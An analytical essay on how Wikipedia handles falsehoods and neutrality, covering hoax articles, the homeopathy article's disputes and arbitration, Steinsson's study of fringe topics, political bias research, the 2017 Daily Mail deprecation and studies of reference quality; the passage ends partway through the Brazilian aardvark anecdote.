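The falsehoods that last longest are well written and sit on pages that few people watch. In May 2005, the same month as the false biography of Seigenthaler, somebody created an article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly a god of the Aboriginal Australians. The name is probably "Jared Owens" with the spacing and punctuation changed. The article stayed up until March 2015. It was too short and dull to attract suspicion, and it wasn't about a real person who could complain, as Seigenthaler did.

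The article on the Bicholim conflict is more worrying, because people did look at it. It described at length a war that never happened, between the Portuguese rulers of Goa and the Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. It appeared in 2007, and that year a reviewer approved it as a "good article", a quality rating that very few Wikipedia pages have. The reviewer had seen that it cited sources but evidently didn't look them up. The article lasted until the end of 2012, when an editor searched for the books in its footnotes and found that they didn't exist.

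Checking that a source exists is not always enough either. Haohan Shi, a doctoral candidate at Northwestern University, and colleagues found 1,181 Wikipedia citations to scientific papers that journals had retracted, usually because of serious error or misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors had added just over half of the citations before the retraction. Editors corrected many of these quickly, but the median correction took 3.68 years. Editors added another fifth after the retraction, with no warning to readers.

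An editor who cites a paper before the journal retracts it has done nothing wrong, and any patroller would accept the footnote. The retraction doesn't change the Wikipedia article, so there is no edit for a filter to block, a bot to score or a watchlist to display.

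## The homeopathy article: neutrality, disputes and arbitration

An editor can check whether a god was invented or a paper retracted, and correct the article. It is harder for editors to agree on how to describe something that many people believe in but almost no scientist does. They have faced this problem with homeopathy since Wikipedia's first year. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann devised homeopathy in 1796, on the principle that a substance that causes symptoms in healthy people will cure the same symptoms in the sick. Homeopaths dilute the substance repeatedly, often until no molecule of it is left.

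Wikipedia's article on homeopathy once reported a controversy between advocates and critics. Since 2015 it has opened by calling homeopathy a pseudoscience. Editors defended both versions under the same neutrality policy.

### Four openings

Steinsson tracked the opening sections of this article and 62 others from 2001 to 2020, scoring each from 1, for openings that make a fringe view look legitimate, to 5, for openings that reject it. Skepchick's *Study*, a post on a sceptics' blog, gives the wordings of the homeopathy opening and their dates.

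| Score | Steinsson's category | Treatment of the fringe view | Wording on homeopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fringe normalization | No criticism | None |
| 2 | Teach the controversy | A live dispute between two sides | 2001: "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| 3 | False balance | More weight on the critics, with room for rebuttal | 2006: "regarded as pseudoscience" |
| 4 | Identification of the fringe view | Rejected by the scientific community, with some space for supporters | 2013: "the scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham" |
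| 5 | Proactive fringe-busting | Rejected as a matter of fact | 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

The last step is a small change in wording that matters a good deal to editors. "The scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham" reports what scientists think, and would be true even if they were mistaken. "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" is attributed to no one, so the encyclopedia itself is asserting it, which editors call writing in Wikipedia's own voice. The rudest phrase in the sequence appeared much earlier, in 2006, when the opening quoted a medical review that had called homeopathy "placebo therapy at best and quackery at worst". That opening still scored only 3, because it attributed the insult to the review.

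### How one policy allowed both

The due weight of a view depends on its support in reliable sources, so a belief held by half the population gets no extra space if those sources reject it. Some subjects may have only one well-recognized view, according to a summary of the policy quoted in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia* (2021).

In 2003 Wales suggested a test that is still part of the policy. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily be able to cite standard reference works for it. If a significant minority hold it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by a tiny minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore has no section on whether it is flat, but flat-earth belief has its own article. Homeopathy also has its own article, where editors can explain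 Hahnemann's ideas at length, as long as readers can tell that scientists reject them.

Under the policy, editors should also attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to whoever holds them, but state uncontested facts plainly, without "scientists say". So they may state "homeopathy is a pseudoscience" as fact only if nobody seriously contests it, which depends on whose objections count.

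Suppose editors find 40 publications on whether homeopathic remedies work better than a placebo. Twenty are in general medical journals, of which 19 conclude that the remedies don't and one that they do. The other 20 come from homeopathic journals and associations, and all 20 conclude that they do. An editor who considers all 40 reliable would count 21 to 19 in homeopathy's favour, and could fairly write "advocates say, critics say". An editor who considers only the medical journals reliable would count 19 to 1 against, and could reasonably treat the matter as settled. Both would be applying due weight correctly, but they disagree about which sources are reliable.

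According to Steinsson, editors in the early years took the more inclusive approach. They accepted weak sources as long as the article attributed the claims, and disapproved of anyone who took sides in Wikipedia's own voice. Sanger, who drafted the policy, had intended something like this. Wales was more relaxed about what the policy meant, and said in 2006 that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

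### One dispute, six steps

Suppose an editor deletes the first three words of the sentence "Critics say that homeopathic remedies work no better than a placebo", and another editor reverts the change. Their dispute can go through as many as six steps.

| Step | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Any editor | Which version readers see for the moment |
| Talk page | Mostly people who follow the article | The wording, if they can agree |
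| Noticeboard | Editors from across the site with an interest in, say, neutrality or fringe theories | Whether the wording or its sources fit a policy |
| Request for comment | Anyone who answers a public notice | The wording, by a consensus that later editors are expected to respect |
| Administrators | Elected individuals | Who may edit, and whether to protect the page |
| Arbitration Committee | An elected panel, usually of 13 to 18 | Binding restrictions and bans |

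Steinsson found that one group on the article's talk page objected to citing the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*. This group wanted the article to present sceptical studies as opinion and include replies from homeopathic organisations. The other group wanted it to state the studies' findings as fact and leave the organisations out. Both groups could quote the neutrality policy, so quoting it didn't settle the dispute.

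A noticeboard brings in people who don't follow the article. This helps when a few committed editors have worn everybody else out, but the newcomers may have strong views of their own. In a request for comment, an editor asks a specific question, such as whether the article should drop "critics say". The discussion usually lasts about a month, and then an editor who took no part judges the outcome. Under the consensus policy, that editor should weigh arguments rather than count votes, but Steinsson reports that a proposal usually needs support from about two-thirds of the participants, and their comments must show some knowledge of the rules.

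The old sentence normally stays up while editors disagree, so a minority can block a change by preventing agreement. This favours whichever side got its wording in first.

Editors can go to the administrators at any point if someone misbehaves, for example by reverting the sentence more than three times in a day.

Few disputes reach the Arbitration Committee. The pages for its homeopathy case (*Requests for arbitration/Homeopathy*) show how a case proceeds. The people involved make opening statements, which nobody may alter, and submit evidence on a separate page. On a third page, the "workshop", anyone can propose principles, findings and penalties. The arbitrators then vote on a final decision, and administrators enforce it. Cases can get very long. In 2006 the workshop for the pseudoscience case became so unmanageable that a clerk had to move the proposed principles to their own page (*Requests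 for arbitration/Pseudoscience/Workshop*).

### Why arbitrators avoid content

Wikipedia's arbitrators are its highest panel, but they don't decide what articles should say. Editors elect them for their experience and temperament, and nobody checks whether they know any pharmacology. If they ruled on articles, they would be an editorial board like Nupedia's, but without its academic expertise. A binding ruling would also be hard to change when new evidence came out, whereas editors can reopen an ordinary consensus.

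The evidence pages of the 2006 case show the kind of question the arbitrators were avoiding. In *Requests for arbitration/Pseudoscience/Evidence* (2006), two editors argued about a citation that one of them had moved from an article on "intrinsic redshift" to a related one. Intrinsic redshift is the idea that some of the reddening of light from distant objects is not caused by their motion or by the expansion of the universe. The other editor thought the neutrality policy should forbid the move. The first disparaged one of the theory's proponents in reply, and called his opponent "an amateur looking from the outside in". An arbitrator who knows no cosmology can tell that this is rude, but not whether the citation was in the right place.

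The weakness of this rule is that when arbitrators ban someone for how they argue, that person's arguments also disappear from the talk page, whatever their merits. If more people on one side lose their temper, or if that side reverts more often because it is outnumbered, rulings on conduct will gradually change the content.

### The rulings of 2005 and 2006

Steinsson singles out two early cases. In the first, in 2005, editors fought over whether articles on climate change should reflect the scientific consensus or give weight to people who disputed it. The 2006 *New Yorker* article that featured Essjay also described what happened to William Connolley, a climate modeller who had clashed with a sceptic over the greenhouse effect. After three months, the committee limited Connolley to one revert a day. It later lifted the restriction, and he became an administrator. Evidently, editors could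 be punished for edit warring even if they were right about the climate. Steinsson still counts the case as a victory for the mainstream side, because the ruling supported some of its views and most of the editors punished in the two cases were prolific members of the other side.

The second case, *Requests for arbitration/Pseudoscience* (2006), opened on 12 October and closed on 3 December. The arbitrators again imposed penalties for conduct, but they also sorted unorthodox theories into four groups. Editors could simply label obviously bogus theories as pseudoscience. If a theory had a following but scientists generally considered it pseudoscience, as with astrology, editors could report that judgement and put the theory in the pseudoscience category. If only some critics made the charge, as with psychoanalysis, editors could report it but generally shouldn't apply the label themselves.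 Rival theories with support among scientists did not count as pseudoscience.

The arbitrators wrote none of the homeopathy article, but they had told editors which sentences they could safely write, so their decision is hard to describe as a ruling on conduct alone. Homeopathy fits best in the same category as astrology, so the ruling clearly protected the wording "regarded as pseudoscience". It gave less protection to "is a pseudoscience", which editors took another nine years to adopt.

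Editors also kept citing the decision as a precedent in unrelated disputes. On Wikipedia's fringe theories noticeboard, *Fringe theories/Noticeboard/Archive 41* (2014), editors argued about miracles attributed to the Indian guru Sathya Sai Baba. One relied on a book that a mediator had accepted as reliable in 2006. Another cited the pseudoscience ruling to argue that the guideline on fringe theories covers religious claims too. The committee has amended the case five times since, and administrators can now ban an editor from the whole subject of pseudoscience without a new case.

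Meanwhile, editors were writing guidelines to cover what the neutrality policy left open, including one on reliable sources in 2005, one on fringe theories in 2007 and one on medical sources in 2008. A fairly small group of experienced editors did most of the drafting, and Steinsson finds that many of them were on the mainstream side. The medical guideline mattered most for homeopathy because it set a higher standard for health claims, which a source such as an association of homeopaths would struggle to meet. Editors later ranked news outlets in a similar way.

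### Steinsson's explanation

The homeopathy article's path was typical of the 63 articles. None moved towards making a fringe view look more legitimate. Older articles tended to start low on the scale and rise, while newer ones tended to start high. The subjects ranged from vaccine hesitancy and conversion therapy to the "Lost Cause", a myth that plays down slavery as the reason the Confederacy fought the American Civil War.

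Steinsson argues that the policy stayed much the same while the people interpreting it changed. He sorts the editors into an "anti-fringe" and a "pro-fringe" camp. On his account, the anti-fringe camp won some early disputes, and some of the losers gave up or got banned. The winners then had more experience and more votes for the next dispute, so they won that too. Being outnumbered also made it easier to break the rules. An editor who reverts three opponents once each has made three reverts and is close to a block, while each opponent may have made only one.

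Some pro-fringe editors adapted to the reading of the policy that they had opposed, and so helped to entrench it. A few, for example, began to insist that if the *New York Times* criticised a left-wing politician, Wikipedia should state the criticism as fact.

To see whether this happened across the site, Steinsson looked at five hotly contested votes on how the neutrality policy applies to fringe subjects. He checked which participants were still active, which had left or cut back, and which had been banned or blocked. Pro-fringe voters dropped out at a higher rate. Many of those who left had been prolific, he adds, whereas many of the people who left from the other side had never edited much.

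This is good evidence that the two sides did not shrink equally, but weaker evidence that losing caused people to leave. People who defend unpopular views on Wikipedia may also be more combative, and might have been banned eventually even if they had won a few disputes. In their farewell messages, retired pro-fringe editors often complained of bias and of the futility of fighting a "cabal", while other retiring editors gave different reasons. These messages are only slight evidence that losing drove editors away, because people who leave after an argument tend to blame it for their departure.

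### The rivals

Steinsson considers whether events outside Wikipedia could explain the change. Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote came too late, since most of these articles had been changing for years by 2016. Some editors did change their views, but Steinsson found that many in both camps voted the same way for years, which counts against a gradual shift in line with public attitudes. Nor does he think that newcomers brought new ideas, because newcomers who edit against the established interpretation soon get into trouble. Many of the earliest editors already had scientific training.

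He is less convincing on whether the sources changed. He replies that the news media and scientists did not all move in one direction on all 63 subjects. He may be right, but they could have moved on some, and homeopathy is a good candidate. In August 2005 *The Lancet* published a comparison of 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine, which found the results compatible with homeopathy being a placebo. The article's opening became markedly more critical in 2006. In March 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reported that there was no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any health condition. That year editors began to call homeopathy a pseudoscience outright. The timing may be a coincidence, and scientists had rejected homeopathy long before 2005, but editors who merely followed the sources would have had better ones to cite each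 time.

The two explanations are compatible. A new review is useful only if editors agree to give it more weight than to a homeopaths' association, and a determined minority could have kept blocking that agreement.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, tried to quantify how well Steinsson's evidence supports his theory. They divided his article into 23 observations. Two AI agents, one instructed to be charitable to Steinsson and the other to be sceptical, coded each observation, and the researchers checked the results. Both agents coded the same 12 observations as favouring his theory, and they agreed on none that favoured its rivals. The researchers set the other 11 aside as ambiguous.

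They then calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one theory than under another. They assumed that if Steinsson is right, more than half of all the evidence he might have found would support him, and that if he is wrong, no more than half would. Treating every proportion within each range as equally likely, the factor for *k* favourable observations out of *N* is

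*S* / (2^(*N*+1) − *S*),

where *S* is the sum of the binomial coefficients "*N* + 1 choose *j*" for *j* from 0 to *k*. With 12 out of 12, *S* is 8,191 and 2^13 is 8,192, so the factor is 8,191. If the rival theories get the most favourable assumption, that exactly half of the evidence would support Steinsson, it is still 630. The researchers treat 20 as strong evidence on the first calculation.

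These numbers are impressive, but they depend on how the observations were coded. If four of the twelve observations favoured a rival explanation, the first factor would drop to 6.5 and the second to 1.1. The twelve include Steinsson's own tests of four rival explanations, all of which he rejected. A reader who thinks he was wrong to reject all four could therefore get a result below the threshold without disputing anything else.

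The observations also all come from an article written to argue for the theory. López and colleagues calculate that the conclusion would hold unless favourable evidence had been about five and a half times as easy to find as unfavourable evidence. That would be a severe bias in a search of an archive, but it is more plausible in a published article, whose author chose what to include.

### What the scores leave out

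Steinsson coded the openings by hand because a person can notice the difference between "is" and "is regarded as", which a program counting words might miss. The scores therefore depend on his judgement. He published his classifications, so others can check them, but he reported no test of whether a second person would have given the same scores. He also scored only the opening sections. A commenter on The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), which reviewed the study, suggested scoring whole articles to see whether the openings reflect them.

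The choice of articles may matter more. Steinsson picked subjects that people had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. Such a list would probably leave out a once-fringe idea that scientists later accepted, and the article on that idea might have moved the other way. It is therefore less surprising that none of the 63 did.

The scale measures firmness, not accuracy. For homeopathy, the firmest opening is also the best supported. But the sample includes articles on politics, abortion and international relations, where a confident statement in Wikipedia's own voice might go further than the evidence supports.

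### The charge of political bias

Steinsson defines the anti-fringe camp as "anti-conspiracy theories, anti-pseudoscience, and liberal", and the pro-fringe camp as friendlier to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism. The Signpost objected that he gave little justification for including politics and had not released his classification of individual editors. The objection to including politics is strong, because plenty of people on the left use homeopathy and plenty of conservatives think it is nonsense, and neither group fits his camps. The definition also makes it impossible to tell whether Wikipedia drove out bad arguments or conservatives.

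Some conservative editors have no doubt which it was. Steinsson quotes one, with about 65,000 edits, who blamed administrators for treating editors unequally "based on politics", a shortage of allies on contested pages, and policies that favour the older American media. The last two complaints are very close to Steinsson's own explanation, though he thinks the result was an improvement.

Harvard Business School researchers Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the political slant of Wikipedia and *Britannica* by counting phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other, such as "illegal immigration" for Republicans and "trade deficit" for Democrats. Wikipedia's articles on American politics leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica*'s. But according to *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, a copy of Wikipedia's own article on the subject, the gap narrowed as articles were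 revised more, and it was statistically negligible for those with substantial revision. This suggests that readers should worry less about famous disputed articles than about pages few people have worked on.

Their earlier work doesn't fit Steinsson's account well. In 2012 they found that Wikipedia's political coverage had drifted from left to right, mainly because new articles leaned Republican, and they later found that most articles changed only mildly from their initial slant. The 63 articles Steinsson studied changed a great deal, probably because he chose contentious subjects.

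A more recent study, from a conservative American think tank in 2024, measured the sentiment and emotion around political terms (Bayer, 2024, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*). Terms associated with the right tended to appear in more negative language, and the report called the bias "mild to moderate".

Both methods detect differences in language, which can exist without a breach of the neutrality policy. If reliable sources report more misconduct by one party's politicians, due weight requires an article to reflect that, and the article will sound more negative about that party. Due weight also requires the article to reflect any slant in the sources themselves. To separate the editors' bias from the sources', someone would have to compare each article with the sources it could have used. Even that wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks Wikipedia treats the wrong sources as reliable.

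Researchers have had little help with such problems. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a white paper, notes that Wikipedia's noticeboards are for editors' own discussions and were never meant for systematic study by outsiders.

### Sanger's proposals and his ban

Sanger has argued for more than a decade that Wikipedia leans left. In 2025 he published nine proposals for reform. He wanted to restore the original neutrality policy, abolish the lists of banned sources, and allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view. Editors would stop calling their decisions "consensus". An elected legislature would make policy, the most powerful editors would have to reveal their identities, and the public could rate articles. He also wanted to repeal a rule that lets editors ignore other rules, and to make indefinite blocks very rare.

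Some of these proposals address real problems. Steinsson's account implies that the people who now decide what neutrality means are disproportionately those who won the earlier arguments, and a legislature with a wider electorate might reduce their influence. Regular review of long blocks would take little effort. But restoring the original policy would also bring back something like the old homeopathy article, and a reader who wanted to know whether the remedies work would again learn only that advocates and critics disagree. Competing articles would leave the dispute to readers instead of editors, and readers are usually less able to settle it.

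Sanger also returned to the site and tried to start a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. In June 2026 editors banned him indefinitely for canvassing, or recruiting people from outside to sway a discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* quotes an editor who thought he had only tried to build "a right-wing/conservative pressure group within Wikipedia". According to Slashdot's article of the same title, Sanger responded that the ban proved Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity, while editors said he had ignored an earlier warning.

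Britta Gustafson, an active editor, defended the ban in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*. She granted that the site has gaps and biases and would gain from contributors of any viewpoint. But she insisted that starting the group was not itself an offence, and that the rule on canvassing protects open discussion from outside pressure. To win a dispute, she advises editors to cite the best sources, stay calm and escalate "one step at a time". This is sensible advice, but it suits people who already know how the dispute process works.

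The rule is reasonable, since a two-thirds majority in a discussion means little if one side has summoned its followers. The ban isn't evidence of whether Wikipedia's political articles are biased, because someone can break a rule on conduct and still be right about content, as Connolley had found in 2005. But it does remove another critic from the discussions where editors decide what neutrality means.

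### What mixed groups do

A 2013 study of Wikipedia editors who had declared themselves Democrats or Republicans, summarised in *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, found that they did not avoid working with the other side, and suggested that being Wikipedians might matter more to them than their party did. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) found that contributors were more likely to edit articles that leaned against their own views, and that their contributions became less slanted as they gained experience.

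In a 2019 paper, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated editors' politics from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and checked the estimates against a survey. Articles by balanced groups of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those by groups that leaned one way. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. Balanced groups also had longer debates on talk pages, focused more on substance and cited Wikipedia's policies more often.

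The researchers did not assign anyone to a group, so part of the link may come from good articles attracting a wider range of people. They also judged quality by Wikipedia's own standards, which reward good structure and sourcing and may miss a slant that most editors share.

Still, the finding suggests that the departures Steinsson describes may have done some harm. Editors who wanted to give homeopathy's advocates equal standing were defending a worse article, and readers have lost little by their absence. But if the same disputes also drove away conservatives with no interest in pseudoscience, the articles on politics lost some of the people who would have objected to a loaded word or a missing source.

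## The Daily Mail decision of 2017: which sources may be cited

The homeopathy dispute was largely about which publications were reliable, a question Wikipedia's editors have never permanently settled. They wrote general rules in the early years and later began rating publications one by one. In their best-known rating, made in February 2017, they decided that articles should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper with one of the world's most popular news websites.

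### Where was it published?

Many early articles had weak sources or none, as the later backlog of unsourced biographies showed. The rules on sources grew piecemeal. The ban on original research began largely to deal with amateur physicists. Wales explained in 2004 that editors couldn't judge a new theory of physics, but they could check whether a reputable journal had published it. He thought the same principle would work for history.

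The verifiability policy extends this reasoning to every fact. It moves authority from the contributor to the source, as Avieson argues in *Editors, sources and the go back button*. In her example, editors would probably remove a doctor's statement if it came from a YouTube video, but would accept it if the *New York Times* or the *Guardian* had quoted it. The doctor knows just as much in either case, but a newspaper has staff who are supposed to check what it prints, and a Wikipedia editor who knows no medicine can look up whether it printed the statement.

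The author of a source still matters, unlike the author of the Wikipedia article that cites it. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, "source" can mean a work, its writer, the publication it appeared in or the publisher, and all four affect reliability. A recognised expert's personal website may be acceptable on the expert's own subject if independent publishers have already printed their work in that field, but never for statements about other living people. The best sources have a professional structure for checking facts, and an exceptional claim needs several good sources. Sources don't have to be neutral, because Wikipedia's editors are responsible for keeping the article neutral.

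The guideline on medical sources is stricter. According to Avieson, the medical editors insist on textbooks, peer-reviewed papers or reports from prominent medical institutes, and reject papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed. A good newspaper can therefore be a reliable source for an election result but not for the effects of a drug.

The policy's old slogan, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth", made all this sound worse than it was. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel took it literally in *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2008. In a passage that The Dish (2008) reprinted, he complained that objective truth wasn't "all that important" on Wikipedia, and that a statement qualified because it had appeared in some other publication, ideally one in English and free online. *Wikipedia's epistemological methods*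 (2008), a blog post on the History News Network, described how some people saw the rule as a postmodern theory of truth and others as a practical concession to the way Wikipedia works.

The practical reading is the better one. In a fuller version of the sentence on Wikipedia, the test was whether readers could check that a reliable source had published the material, "not whether editors think unsourced material is true". Another essay by editors, *Verifiable but not false*, denies that the slogan ever meant indifference to truth and discusses how to keep known falsehoods out. Editors eventually moved the slogan to a footnote, and the policy now says that a verifiable statement isn't guaranteed a place in an article.

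Garfinkel was still right that the rule has a cost, because Wikipedia can be only as accurate as the publications its editors accept.

### The case against the Mail

Editors had been arguing about the *Daily Mail* since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement in The Signpost. In January 2017 one of them opened a request for comment on whether to keep using it. The discussion closed on 8 February.

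Those who wanted to stop citing the paper pointed to its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", and gave examples. Their opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects, that it might have been more reliable in the past, and that other newspapers got things wrong too. Vuelio's *Daily Mail banned by Wikipedia as an 'unreliable source'* reported that some opponents suspected the real motive was dislike of the paper.

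The administrators who closed the discussion found a consensus against the *Mail*. In their decision, quoted by TheJournal.ie, they called it "generally unreliable" and generally prohibited its use as a reference, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". They also said editors should stop treating coverage in the *Mail* as evidence that a subject deserved an article. *Wikipedia editors ban 'unreliable' Daily Mail as source* (2017), a news agency report, said that editors had "voted" for a ban, but the closers had to weigh the arguments rather than count votes, and their wording left room for exceptions.

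The main answer to the claim that the *Mail* was reliable on some subjects was that a better newspaper would usually have the same facts. This works for a general election or a royal wedding, which every paper covers, but not for a story that only the *Mail* has. Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources says of such cases that "it may be valid to assume that the material in question is incorrect". That goes too far, because some exclusives are true. Editors can reasonably leave such a story out until another paper confirms it, without assuming it is false.

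Some objected that other papers were as bad. The reply was that editors could discuss those papers as well, and they later discussed the *Sun*, the *Daily Star* and the *Mail*'s sister paper, the *Mail on Sunday*.

The suspicion about motives is harder to test. *The Times* shared it, writing in an editorial quoted by Press Gazette that Wikipedia's editors seemed less concerned with accuracy than with "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". But the editors rated *The Times* and the *Daily Telegraph*, which are also conservative, as generally reliable, so conservative opinions alone can't have been enough to condemn a newspaper, though they may have made editors more willing to believe criticism of one.

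Someone could have compared the *Mail*'s error rate with those of several rivals by drawing a few hundred stories at random from the papers, removing the papers' names and having people check the facts, much as *Nature* did with encyclopedias. The closing decision cited no such comparison. It relied on the *Mail*'s reputation and on examples that the paper's critics had chosen because they were bad. The *Mail* may well have deserved its rating, and Wales, who supported the decision, had no doubt that it ran false stories. But editors couldn't tell from the discussion how much worse it was than the newspapers they continued to cite.

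The *Mail*'s spokesman told the *Guardian* that it was "hard to know whether to laugh or cry". He added that the paper had already banned its journalists from using Wikipedia as a sole source. Both bans could be sensible, and Wikipedia also bars its own editors from citing Wikipedia articles as sources.

Editors reconsidered the decision in 2019 and upheld it. The Foundation took no part in the original decision, and told reporters in 2017 that such questions were up to the volunteers.

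### What deprecation does

The *Mail* became the first "deprecated source", a publication that editors have agreed should generally not be cited for facts. According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, if an unregistered person or someone with an account less than seven days old adds a link to such a source, a bot usually reverts the edit. Editors with older accounts usually see a warning when they try to save. They can dismiss it and save anyway, but the software tags the edit so that others can find it.

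This is weaker than blacklisting, a measure aimed mainly at spam, which prevents editors from saving the link. Editors can still cite the *Mail* for its own statements, for example in an article about the newspaper. Editors have also noted that its older reporting may be better.

The decision left thousands of existing links to the *Mail* in place, and the closers encouraged volunteers to review and replace them. According to the information page, editors shouldn't remove such citations indiscriminately, but they disagree about what that means. In a December 2021 discussion on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365*, 2021), one editor called another's removal of a deprecated source "obscene" and said that deprecated did not mean "to be removed on sight". David Gerard, who had removed it, replied that reliable sources already supported the specific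 claim. That was a good reply in that case, but where no better source is at hand, deleting the footnote and keeping the sentence makes the article worse, because the reader no longer knows that the claim came from a tabloid.

By the end of January 2021, four years after the *Mail* decision, editors had deprecated 38 more sources.

| Year | Sources deprecated | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | Breitbart News, InfoWars, Occupy Democrats |
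| 2019 | 18 | *The Sun*, *The Epoch Times*, Last.fm |
| 2020 | 14 | RT, China Global Television Network, *The Mail on Sunday* |
| January 2021 | 1 | Jihad Watch |

The list is more varied than its reputation suggests. It includes American political sites, most of them on the right, and their inclusion revived the charge of political bias. It also includes Russian, Chinese and Iranian state broadcasters, music databases that anyone can edit and amateur websites on the British peerage. Editors added only 13 more sources in the next three years and four months, perhaps because they had already dealt with the ones they argued about most.

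Wikipedia's editors deprecate a source mainly to avoid having the same argument about it repeatedly, not to rank it among the world's worst publications. They have not deprecated *The Onion*, because hardly anyone seriously proposes it as a source of facts.

### How editors rate a source

In 2018 editors started a list of "perennial sources", the ones that kept coming up for discussion.

| Rating | What an editor may do | Example |
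|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it for facts within its expertise | *The New York Times* |
| No consensus, or special considerations | Decide case by case | *Newsweek* since 2013 |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about another living person | Customer reviews on Amazon |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in exceptional cases, after a warning | *Daily Mail* |
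| Blacklisted | Nothing, because the software blocks the link | Natural News |

Anyone who wants to change a source's rating starts a discussion on the reliable sources noticeboard, usually a request for comment if the source is important. In September 2021, for example, Gerard asked about NewsBlaze, a news site that Wikipedia's articles cited 348 times. The discussion (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 353*, 2021) offered four options, from generally reliable down to deprecation. Gerard chose the last, and editors deprecated the site twelve days later.

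Wikipedia's list of perennial sources has no authority of its own. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* describes itself as a summary of editors' discussions and warns that even an excellent source can be unreliable on technical subjects outside its field. A later copy adds that the list covers only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed. A publication's absence from the list therefore doesn't show whether it is reliable, though a busy editor may easily mistake absence for approval.

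Ratings can also depend on the subject. In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia's editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still generally reliable on hate groups in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. In 2010, editors considered Fox News biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for science and politics in 2020, and by June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on both.

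Some sources have different ratings for different years, so an editor has to check an article's date as well as its source. Editors treat the technology site CNET as generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus about the next two years. From November 2022 they rate it generally unreliable, because it had begun publishing error-ridden articles generated by AI.

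### Counting missing and bad references

Researchers also used the ratings to measure reference quality. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) followed two groups of English articles from 2010 to 2020: a random sample of 20,000 and the 10,000 most viewed.

Their first measure, "reference need", is the share of sentences that ought to have a citation but don't. A machine-learning program gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to need one. If *P* is the set of sentences scoring above 0.5, and *c* is 1 for a sentence with a footnote and 0 for one without, then

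reference need = 1 − (sum of *c* over *P*) / (number of sentences in *P*).

An article with ten such sentences, six of them footnoted, scores 0.4. The second measure, "reference risk", is the share of an article's citations that go to deprecated or blacklisted sites. One such citation out of 20 gives a score of 0.05.

Average reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade. By the end, more than 60 percent of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk was below 1 percent throughout. It began to fall on the most viewed pages in 2016 and on the random ones in 2018, the year editors started the list. Popular pages did better on both measures, and biographies were among the worst for risky sources. Articles on mathematics and physics had many sentences without footnotes, possibly because their writers relied on the equations instead.

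Baigutanova and colleagues also found that references to a source lasted a median of 146 days in the year before editors classified it as deprecated or blacklisted, and 45 days in the year after. This is the best evidence that the ratings changed what editors did, though the editors who pushed for a rating may simply have gone on to remove the references themselves. The main analysis left out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors had debated their status so many times. It therefore doesn't show what happened after the most famous decision, the one on the *Daily Mail*.

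The researchers also found that the share of articles citing at least one of the 54 deprecated or blacklisted sites fell from 0.95 percent before 2018 to 0.17 percent in March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing a site on an independent list of 791 false, misleading or satirical news sites stayed at 0.65 percent. Some of those citations may be legitimate, for instance in articles about the sites. But editors seem to have removed citations to the sites on their own list without becoming noticeably stricter about others. The researchers acknowledge that their low figures for reference risk are therefore a minimum.

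Neither measure shows whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A footnote to a leading journal counts as safe even if the paper is about something else or the journal has since retracted it. Readers are unlikely to notice, because only about 0.3 percent of page visitors click on a citation.

The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes SIDE, an AI system trained on the references in Wikipedia's best articles. It looks for citations that don't seem to support the text and suggests replacements. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023, people preferred SIDE's suggestion to the existing citation 70 percent of the time among the tenth of citations it rated most doubtful. This is a promising way to find bad citations, but the test doesn't measure how common they are, because it concentrated on the ones most likely to be bad.

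### The Brazilian aardvark

All these methods assume that the source did not get its information from Wikipedia. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called the animal the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa.

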